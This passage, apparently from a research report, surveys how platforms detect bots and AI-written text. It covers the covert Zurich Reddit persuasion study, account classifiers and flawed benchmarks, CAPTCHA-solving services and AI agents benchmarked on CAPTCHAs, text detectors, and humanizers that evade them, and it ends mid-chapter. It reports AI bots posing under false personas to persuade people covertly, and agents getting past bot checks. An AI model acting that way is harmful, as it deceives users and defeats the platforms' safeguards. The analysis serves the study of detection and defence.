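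A delta also doesn't show a lasting change of mind, and a later field experiment suggests that hidden persuasion can be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift after one openly persuasive conversation. Unlike the Reddit users, these participants knew they were talking to a machine and had not asked anyone to change their mind, so the result does not contradict the Reddit finding.

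The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. The bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators objected above all to the lack of consent and to the profiling of individual users. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. But they said that the study would have been impossible with disclosure, that its question was important enough to justify it, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

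The moderators could fairly reply that the researchers could have asked them first and still kept the secrecy they needed. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum. That test deceived nobody on the forum, but it could not show how people respond to a live bot.

The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" (Futurism, *Reddit Drama Escalates*) and had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers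 who conducted secret AI experiment*) and permanently stopped using the data (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The claim of a three- to sixfold advantage therefore rests on a withdrawn draft.

### What reports can add, and what suspicion costs

User reports are too unreliable to justify removing an account, but they can help a platform decide which accounts to examine first. They are most useful when users know something the platform doesn't. If a dating conversation moves to an encrypted app and turns to money, the user may be the only honest person who has seen it, and their report of what happened is much better evidence than a hunch about writing style. Reports can also help train classifiers. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, retraining on reported accounts improved one classifier's F1 score by 20% on the fourth day, though retraining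 had lowered its performance on the second and third days.

Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, which limits how much reports can help. Reports are also open to the same Sybil attack as votes. The bots on DartPost did not report anyone, but on a real site an operator with fifty accounts could report the same person fifty times. If the platform automatically suspended accounts after a certain number of reports, the operator could get that person suspended.

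People often mistake other people for machines. Judges took a third of real chat partners for machines in the 2024 Turing test, and nearly half of the real profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' later experiments. DartPost's users reported 36% of the active people as bots. All these participants had been asked to look for machines, so users of an ordinary site would presumably accuse fewer people and catch fewer bots. But if users of a site with 4% bots made errors at the same rates as judges in the 2024 test, about 19 of every 20 accounts they called bots would belong to people.

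People who write formally or in a second language probably face more of this suspicion than others, because Jakesch and colleagues' participants took both long words and grammatical mistakes as signs that a profile was AI-written. The suspicion can do harm even if a platform doesn't act on it. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted others less when they suspected them of using AI to write about themselves. On a dating app, a person under suspicion may stop getting replies and never learn why.

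Widespread suspicion of bots also makes honest conversation less useful. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if its users doubted they were talking to people. A Retraction Watch reader commented that no online argument would change their mind any more if such bots became common.

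It is hard for someone accused of being a bot to prove otherwise in writing. The obvious evidence is slang, typos and a story from their own life, but a model with a persona can produce all three. In Jones and Bergen's longer test, judges still picked GPT-5 over the human partner as the real person in 59% of games after 15 minutes of conversation.

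## Account classifiers and CAPTCHAs: benchmark tests

Besides its writing, an account has an age, a posting rhythm and a list of accounts it follows, and software can examine these for millions of accounts at once. An account classifier uses such records to estimate the probability that an account is a bot. Researchers often report accuracy above 95%, but mostly on test accounts from the same collection as the training accounts. Accuracy is usually much lower on accounts from other sources.

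### From an account's records to a verdict

Early detectors applied fixed rules. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) groups these rules by what they examined: activity, profile details, the content of posts and the network around the account. Typical rules flagged accounts that posted very often, or that followed far more accounts than followed them. Machine-learning detectors instead learn their rules from accounts already labelled as bots or people.

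An invented Twitter account, Maya48213, is 60 days old, has posted 1,200 times, follows 1,500 accounts and has 50 followers. A classifier first turns this profile into numbers: the account posts 20 times a day, follows 30 accounts for each follower, and has five digits in its nine-character name. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) uses 24 features of this kind. So far, Maya48213 looks like a bot, because the average bot in Katyal's data posted about 26 times a day and followed about 15 accounts per follower, while the average person posted 5 times a day and followed 1.5 accounts per follower.

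*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the order of posts by writing each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. It then compresses the string with the same kind of software that makes zip files. If Maya reposts three times, replies once and repeats this pattern throughout, the 1,200-letter string shrinks to under 30 bytes. A random string of the same length, with all three letters equally common, would need about 240 bytes.

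The classifier can also use the text of posts. Wang and colleagues run two detectors of AI-written text on every post. Because those detectors make mistakes, the classifier receives only summary figures for each account, such as the average score and the share of posts above a cut-off. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to summarise the themes, mood, style and purpose of an account's posts.

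Some classifiers add the graph of who follows whom. By this stage each account is a list of numbers, called a vector, and a graph neural network updates every vector using those of the accounts it is connected to:

new vector = update(old vector, average of the neighbours' vectors)

After two or three rounds, Maya's vector also reflects the accounts its neighbours follow. If many of those accounts resemble known bots, Maya's vector moves closer to the bots' vectors.

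The last step produces one score for "bot" and one for "human", and converts them into a probability:

p(bot) = e^(bot score) / (e^(bot score) + e^(human score))

The classifier gives Maya's account a score of 2.1 for bot and 0.3 for human, which converts to an 86% probability that it is a bot. The platform decides whether that is enough to act on. But Maya could be a person who joined two months ago to help a dog rescue charity and mostly reposts its appeals. The 86% measures how closely the account resembles the bots in the training data, and it is a true probability only if the mix of bots and people on the site is similar to the mix in that data.

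Group methods compare accounts with one another instead of judging each alone. Qiao and colleagues describe earlier work that coded accounts' actions as strings, like DNA, to find coordinated spambots. Ferrara notes that clustering, which sorts similar accounts into groups, needs no labels and so can find new kinds of bot. If forty accounts repost the same links as Maya within seconds of each other, that is much stronger evidence of coordination than anything in Maya's own profile, but fan clubs and paid workers in one office also coordinate.

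### Who decides which accounts are bots

A classifier can only be as good as its labels. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) traced how researchers built the main Twitter datasets.

Cresci-2017, one of the most widely used benchmarks, contains 10,894 bot accounts and 3,474 human accounts. The bots include fake followers that the researchers bought, accounts that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election, and spammers who pushed an app, Amazon products or job offers. The people had all given a sensible answer to a question sent to them on Twitter.

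To build TwiBot-20, researchers started from well-known users and followed their connections outwards. Paid workers labelled the accounts, and the researchers dropped any that the workers disagreed about too much. They automatically counted verified accounts as human. The version that Hays and colleagues analysed has 4,646 bots and 3,632 people.

TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, too many to check by hand. Experts labelled 1,000 of them, and a statistical model combined the outputs of existing detectors to label the rest. A high score on TwiBot-22 may therefore partly measure agreement with those detectors.

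Hand labels can be unreliable because people are bad at recognising bots. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that labellers are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Dropping accounts that labellers classify differently makes the labels more consistent but removes the hard cases a real moderator would have to decide.

### One question can beat a benchmark

Hays and colleagues then tried to match the best published classifiers with very simple decision trees, which classified each account using at most four yes/no questions.

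On the Cresci-2017 dataset, checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" separated people from bots with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes to ask for details. The best published classifier, a deep neural network, was almost perfect on the same data, but this does not look impressive when a rule that has nothing to do with bots did nearly as well.

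A classifier that checked only whether an account was verified reached 82% accuracy on TwiBot-20, about five percentage points below the best published result. On the ten datasets with a published result for comparison, simple decision trees came within five points of that result on seven and within ten points on nine.

Hays and colleagues tested whether a bot classifier trained on some datasets works on others by training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on test accounts from the training datasets, but fell to between 52% and 62% on the left-out dataset in seven of ten cases. It was higher in the other three, where the left-out dataset shared accounts or collection methods with the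 training data.

This test used only four facts about each account: how many accounts it followed, how many followed it, how often it had posted and how many user-made lists included it. A classifier with more information might transfer better. But more data of the same kind would not fix some of the differences between the datasets. Even among bots of a single type, such as fake followers, a simple rule could identify which dataset an account came from.

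### Tests on bots driven by language models

Most of these datasets predate ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two newer ones. Fox8-23 has 1,140 Twitter bots that posted text from language models and 1,140 people. BotSim-24 has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 people. The team trained TRACE-Bot on 60% of each dataset and tested it on a separate 20%. It was 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23 and 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 people in the Fox8-23 test. At that rate, on a site where 4% of accounts are bots, about three in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

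When Wang and colleagues removed parts of TRACE-Bot's input, profile data alone gave the same accuracy as the full input on Fox8-23 and a higher accuracy, 99%, on BotSim-24. Scores from the AI-text detectors alone gave 82% and 80%, respectively. It is odd that a classifier for bots that use language models barely needs their writing, and the reason may be a difference in account age. The people in Fox8-23 come from four collections published between 2017 and 2019, several years before the bots were active, and the profile data include the date an account was created. TRACE-Bot may have learned partly to tell old accounts from new ones. Training it on Fox8-23 and testing it on people and bots collected in the same month would show how much of its accuracy remains.

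Katyal argues for relying on an account's history, because a language model can rewrite posts but cannot change when an account was opened. The test used 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.977 for account history, 0.830 for text and 0.981 for both together.

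Katyal then altered the bots' text to look statistically more human. On a separate test portion, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's stayed at 0.981 because it never uses the text. Katyal also made the alterations with simple rules, not a language model. The comparison does show that the text added little in this dataset, but the history features also have weaknesses. People can buy old accounts, as Katyal acknowledges. In the data, 46% of the people had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, which means that many of the people were public figures and not typical of a site's users. A classifier that relies on account age will also be most likely to mistake new users for bots.

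Qiao and colleagues designed a bot detector to work on datasets it wasn't trained on. They rewrote the profiles from 15 datasets in one standard format, trained a small language model on 13 of them and tested it on the other two, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. During training, a second program predicted which dataset each account came from, and the model was rewarded when the prediction was wrong. This was meant to stop the model from learning dataset quirks of the "earthquake" kind. Training also moved the vectors of bots from different datasets closer together, and did the same for people.

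The table compares methods on TwiBot-20, where calling every account a bot would be right about 56% of the time.

| Method | Training data | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best published classifier found by Hays and colleagues | TwiBot-20 | About 87% |
| Asking only whether the account is verified | TwiBot-20 | 82% |
| Qiao and colleagues' model | 13 other datasets | 80% |
| BotRGCN, a graph neural network | Cresci-2015 | 63% |
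| Hays and colleagues' classifier with four facts | The other datasets | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, simply asked for a verdict | None | 48% |

Eighty per cent is a real improvement on earlier transfers, but no better than checking for the badge. The special training against quirks contributes less than three percentage points. Asking a language model directly did not work, though the model used, GPT-5.4-nano, is small and cheap, and a stronger one might do better.

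On Fox8-23, which includes bots that use language models, the model reached 96.4%, while four conventional classifiers did worse than guessing. But the test may not have been fully independent, because three of the four collections that supplied Fox8-23's human accounts were also among the model's 13 training datasets. Unless Qiao and colleagues removed the duplicates, the model had trained on some of the accounts it was tested on. The TwiBot-20 result is therefore the safer guide to how well the method transfers.

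### Data that outsiders can no longer collect

Researchers could fix many of these problems with fresh, representative samples of accounts, but those have become hard to get. Nearly all the datasets come from Twitter, which for years let researchers download large amounts of data for free, until 2023. For a 2026 study, Katyal used accounts from before paid verification. Katyal notes that the verification badge has since become a weaker sign of a real person, but had no current labelled data to measure how much weaker.

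Old datasets also become harder to use. Hays and colleagues left out two that were available only as lists of account numbers, because too much time had passed to download the accounts again. Katyal could not run Botometer for comparison because it needs live data that nobody can recover for old accounts. Researchers must apply for access to the full labelled versions of TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

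The 49 publications reviewed in *Social Media Bot Detection Research* mostly study Twitter. There is much less public evidence about classifiers on Reddit or Instagram, and outsiders have never had access to dating apps' most useful records, their private messages.

### CAPTCHAs as bot detectors

The people in Cresci-2015, an older dataset, proved they were human partly by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a site sets before it lets a visitor sign up, log in or post. A CAPTCHA is a bot detector because the site treats anyone who fails it as a bot. Its recall is the share of bots that fail, and its false-positive rate is the share of people who fail.

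CAPTCHAs assume that people find the puzzle easy and programs find it hard, and that whoever solves the puzzle is also the visitor. Paid solving broke the second assumption, because a person solves the puzzle, as the test requires, but the site then admits a bot. By 2010, according to Porcelli, a market sold human labour for solving CAPTCHAs at as little as a dollar per thousand.

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services on protected pages they had set up themselves. The services use human workers, software or both, and charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles. All seven passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the "I'm not a robot" box with picture puzzles, in all 100 attempts, so it stopped none of them (a recall of zero). Only two offered to solve the harder puzzles from a rival, hCaptcha. One passed every time and the other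 58% of the time.

Many sites have moved to checks without a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and by default a site accepts scores above 0.5. The paid services passed it only 23% of the time on average, and the best passed 63%. That is a big improvement, but at a 23% success rate one accepted visit still costs only about two cents, even at the highest listed price. The protection therefore depends on whether the site also detects and blocks repeated failures.

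Ousat and colleagues found at least one of four common bot checks on the home pages of 35,786 popular sites, and two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The number of protected sites is higher, because many put these checks on their login pages instead.

### Programs and AI agents against the puzzles

Software can now solve many CAPTCHA puzzles without paid human workers. Porcelli cites a 2024 program that passed every reCAPTCHA v2 challenge in no more attempts than a person needs, and a 2026 program that was more accurate than people on most benchmarks of puzzles requiring visual reasoning. Both programs were built to solve such puzzles, whereas an AI agent is a general model that operates a browser on a user's behalf. The agent has to find the puzzle on the page, understand it, and click or drag in the right place.

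*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such agents on ten types of puzzle, from copying distorted text to sliding a jigsaw piece into place. It also tested them on cluttered pages and on harder versions of five of the types. For eight types, it added a test that checked how the agent moved and clicked as well as its answer. The table gives the success rates of the three strongest agents.

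| Agent | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

All three agents copied the distorted text correctly every time. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was much harder, and the best agent succeeded 56% of the time. The weakest of the eight agents, Qwen-Max, solved 9% of the puzzles on plain pages.

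Checking how agents moved and clicked made the largest difference. On the same eight types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, often because it found the right answer but did not move or click as the rules required. A site could use the same check, but the benchmark compares only agents, so its scores do not show how many people would fail. Someone with a tremor or an unusual pointing device might not move a mouse as expected either. Harder puzzles can also stop people, and Porcelli notes that CAPTCHAs have already become harder for them.

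The agents' scores are also out of date, because all three companies have since released stronger models. Porcelli cites a solver that adapted to each new defence within months, so a gap like the one in the last column would probably close quickly.

A developer can also restrict what its agent will do. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms because of its safety policy. This stops spammers from using Comet to fill in those forms, but they can pick another agent.

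### The platforms' reply: private signals

Platforms can object that academic tests underrate their detection because academic classifiers lack a company's device and network records. The company may also know whether an account shares a payment card with fifty others, or how its owner types. Maya48213 looks suspicious to an outsider, but a phone in normal use for three years would be good evidence that the account belongs to the rescue volunteer, while a device used to open 200 accounts would show that it doesn't.

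The paid services' results support the objection. They passed every picture puzzle from Google but only 23% of the checks that score the visit, so information about the visit clearly helps block them. But Ousat and colleagues also found that attackers can reproduce the signals these checks rely on. Once a check accepted a browser, other agents could use that browser too, at no measurable extra cost per attempt. The researchers argue that this is hard to avoid because attackers can provide any signal that ordinary users can.

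The experiment covered only checks made at login. A social network or dating app can watch an account for weeks, and normal behaviour is harder to fake for weeks than for one visit. Private signals may therefore work much better than these results suggest. They would still do little against a scam worker with a real phone who runs one account by hand.

Hays and colleagues point out that companies keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have. Researchers could test a system independently, with the platform's permission, without the company having to publish it. They could open several hundred bot accounts of different kinds and recruit a large group of real people, including newcomers and people who share a network. The staff who run the detection system would not know which accounts were in the test. After a month, the researchers would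 count how many bots the platform had caught and how many people it had wrongly flagged. Scoring the same accounts again without the device, network and payment data would show how much that data helps.

The group of real people would have to be large. If a platform flags none of *n* people, the researchers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. With 500 people, that limit is 0.6%. In the earlier example of a site with 0.5% bots, 90% precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 people with no false alarms.

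## Detectors of AI-written text: mathematical limits and measured errors

An account classifier can use a sign-up date and a list of followers, but a search engine assessing a page from an unfamiliar site, or a person reading a first message on a dating app, may have little except the text. There are two main kinds of text-only detector. One measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and the other is trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written.

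### Two ways to score a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It mostly writes likely words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. A detector of the first kind runs a text through a model and averages the surprise of each word:

entropy = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln p(word | the words before it)

Here *N* is the number of words, and a low result means the text is predictable. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to this result and ranks texts in the same order.

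An invented dating profile might include the line "I love long walks on the beach." If, after "I love long", the model gives "walks" a probability of 40%, then "on" 50%, "the" 90% and "beach" 80%, the average negative log probability (using natural logs) of those four words is 0.48, which is very low. If the last word is instead "bypass", with a probability of 0.01%, the average rises to 2.73. In a 300-word text, the same swap would raise the average by only 0.03.

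The right cut-off depends on the kind of writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the entropy of Czech texts. In a collection of mostly news and magazines, human texts averaged 3.30 and GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14. Given the spread of scores, a cut-off halfway between these averages would misclassify about 2% of each group. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, so the same cut-off would flag about 85% of them as AI-written.

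A detector of the second kind learns signs of AI writing from the labelled texts. The simplest version counts words. Suppose half of all profiles are AI-written, and one profile contains "love", which is 1.5 times as common in AI-written profiles as in human ones, and "walks" and "beach", which are each twice as common. If the profile's other words are equally common in both, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 6 to 1 that AI wrote it, or a probability of 86%. If "bypass" is five times as common in human profiles, replacing "beach" with "bypass" cuts the probability to 38%.

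Al Ali and colleagues built a word-counting detector too. It was 99% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, but it flagged 80% of the 2020–21 abstracts as AI-written. Pangram, one of the three detectors Graphite used, uses a trained language model instead of word counts. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), it splits a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores.

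### An upper limit for any detector

Better training can correct many such mistakes, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. They state it in terms of AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in Katyal's test of account classifiers), which here is the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one.

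The limit on detection depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Any property of a text, such as mentioning a beach, appears in some share of AI-written texts and some share of human-written texts. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between those two shares for any property, however complicated. TV is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

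Being flagged by a detector is itself a property of a text, so the gap between recall and the false-positive rate cannot exceed TV:

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Plotting the highest recall this allows at each false-positive rate, and taking the area under the line, gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
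|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

An AUROC of 0.875 sounds respectable, but a site that tolerates only 1% false accusations could still miss half of the AI-written texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will write more like people, which would shrink TV and make detection harder. Their evidence comes from small networks that learned an artificial language and from different sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. In the GPT-2 test, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation feasible. We can't infer much about current chatbots from either experiment, because companies train chatbots to answer in a particular manner and not simply to imitate the average writer.

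Recent measurements point the other way. The inequality also works in reverse, because a detector's recall minus its false-positive rate gives a minimum for TV. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models who wrote each of 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones and flagged about 0.01% of the English human-written ones. For documents like those, TV must be about 0.97 or more, so the bound hardly restricts detection. It could still matter for very short texts, or for a model that someone has trained to imitate a particular group of people. (A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's word choices, increases the distance on purpose.)

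### Many texts from one source

The bound also assumes that the detector is given one text at a time. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a suspicious Twitter account usually has many posts. They showed that TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless people and the model write identically. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so a detector needs four times as many texts when that distance is half as large.

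Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 40% of human-written ones. It is right about a single post 60% of the time. If a site classifies an account as a bot when the detector flags most of its posts, it will be right about 85% of the time with 25 posts per account and 98% with 101. With roughly 260 posts, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.05%, the level needed for 90% precision in the earlier example of a site with 0.5% bots.

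Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on text from GPT-2. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so part of the improvement probably came from how the team trained the classifier.

A search engine may therefore be able to classify a site with 200 pages even when it can't be sure about any single page. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) takes a similar approach, running Pangram on many passages from each book and recording the share it flags. A single dating-app message such as "haha yes, you?" gives a detector almost nothing to measure. The company could pool all the messages an account has sent, but scam workers try to move people to another app early, which leaves less text to pool.

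Pooling works less well when the texts depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem requires more texts in that case. A hundred copies of one advert, for example, provide no more evidence than a single copy.

A more serious problem for real people is that pooling posts makes consistent errors worse, even though it removes random ones. The calculation treats each post as a separate random sample of human writing in general, but one person writes all the posts on an ordinary account. If that person's formal style triggers the weak detector 60% of the time, pooling 101 posts has a 98% chance of wrongly classifying them as a machine.

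### Error rates on ordinary text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors with an older, open detector based on RoBERTa. It uses 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and counterparts to each written by four language models. The main results use cut-offs tuned on the same passages, which overstates every detector's accuracy, so the table gives the results at a common cut-off of 0.5.

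| Detector | Human-written passages flagged | AI-written passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2 text, missed little AI-written text only because it flagged nearly everything. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 but under 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a detector that works well on one model's text may not work well on another's. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human-written passages, so by the 3/*n* rule its false-positive rate on such text is probably below about 0.15%.

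Short texts were harder to classify. Even with tuned cut-offs, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews of under 50 words, and GPTZero flagged 3.0%. GPTZero also missed 12% of Claude Opus 4's short reviews, while Pangram missed 1.5%. If 4% of such reviews were AI-written, people would have written about three in ten of those Pangram flagged. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the short passages, and many dating messages are even shorter.

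The detectors have kept up with newer models on longer text. In Desai and colleagues' tests on documents averaging 751 words, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written ones. At those rates, nearly all flagged documents would be AI-written even if AI wrote only one document in 200. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the tests found that general-purpose models matched the company's detector and that one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost much less, at $27 per thousand documents against Pangram's $376.

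The models may have been trained on many of these documents, which come from public benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows whether humans wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

Detectors also disagree more on real articles than their benchmark scores suggest. For the newspaper study, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI-written or mixed.

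Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI-written texts in their non-English benchmark, while the free detector they used for their count of web pages caught 36%.

### Text reworded to avoid detection

Spammers can evade detectors by using software to reword AI-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues had one model repeatedly paraphrase another's output. Detection rates fell sharply for every type of detector they tried, while paid raters still rated most passages highly for grammar and quality.

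Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI-written passages through one. Pangram still caught nearly all of them, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a different humanizer on AI rewrites of scientific abstracts. Pangram missed less than a fifth of the rewrites before they were humanized, but both detectors missed over 96% afterward.

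Pangram has since released a version that, according to the book study, recognises humanized text better. The results will probably keep changing as developers update detectors and humanizers, so a detector's score against last year's humanizer is weak evidence of how well it will detect text from this year's.

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Humanizing lengthened the abstracts from an average of 180 words to 229 and simplified their vocabulary. A garbled abstract is useless to a scientist, but a spam page that exists to carry a link can probably still serve its purpose if some of its text is garbled.

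### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors were also given 88 essays by American eighth-graders and were nearly always right about those. Liang and colleagues suggested that the Chinese students' limited vocabulary made their English predictable.

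Al Ali and colleagues measured the same essays with a newer model and confirmed the difference, with an average entropy of 2.5 for the Chinese students and 2.99 for the Americans. But in Czech, learners' essays had higher entropy than native children's, because spelling and grammar mistakes make words harder to predict. None of the three types of detector they tested in Czech was systematically biased against learners.

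Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The documents came from an editing service that employs one of the researchers. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because the study used one untuned cut-off for every detector. It had no comparison group of native speakers. The study also compared each document with a version that a human editor had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so the detectors were partly reacting to polish, in opposite directions.

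Commercial detectors have done better on unedited human text. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, found that GPTZero flagged none of 72 abstracts from before ChatGPT, half of them by authors in countries where English is not widely spoken. But after a chatbot had improved the wording, GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native authors'. The sample is small, and an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

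Text length may also matter. The detection company Turnitin reported that its false-positive rate differed significantly between the two groups only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is much less reassuring for a dating app, where few profiles are that long, than for a university marking essays.

### When a person and a model both wrote it

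Neither "human" nor "AI" is a correct label for Pratama's improved abstracts, because a person decided what to say and a model chose much of the wording. Karr and colleagues got similar results when they asked a model to refine human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags are mistakes if the reader cares about who did the research rather than who chose the wording.

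Benchmarks and detectors differ in how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. Some of Desai and colleagues' benchmarks label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. A benchmark and Pangram can therefore label the same text differently without either being wrong.

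The surrounding text also affects how a detector classifies a passage. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes giving Pangram an article that openly quotes long passages from ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human and labelled some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In another trial, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed.

Researchers often can't tell how many mistakes a detector makes on recent writing. Pangram flagged 15% of Karr and colleagues' unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any field, so theologians' usual style is unlikely to explain the difference. A larger share of theologians than chemists may be using AI to write or polish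 their abstracts.

Desai and colleagues propose asking separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The best general-purpose models they ran on the full collection answered the second question correctly about 90% of the time. The models were less consistent on a small set of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%.

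Judging separately whether the ideas and the prose came from AI would help a teacher who allows AI editing but not AI arguments. It would help a dating app less, because honest daters and scam workers who have ChatGPT translate their messages are both expressing human ideas in AI prose.

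## Proof of personhood: how the protocols work and what they can guarantee

A site that can't tell who wrote a message can still limit how many accounts each person has, if it can tell whether two accounts belong to different people. But a site has only the information that accounts send it, and in *The Sybil Attack* Douceur showed why that isn't enough to tell one person with two accounts from two people. The proof concerns computers on a network, but much of the reasoning also applies to people on a website.

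### Why somebody has to check

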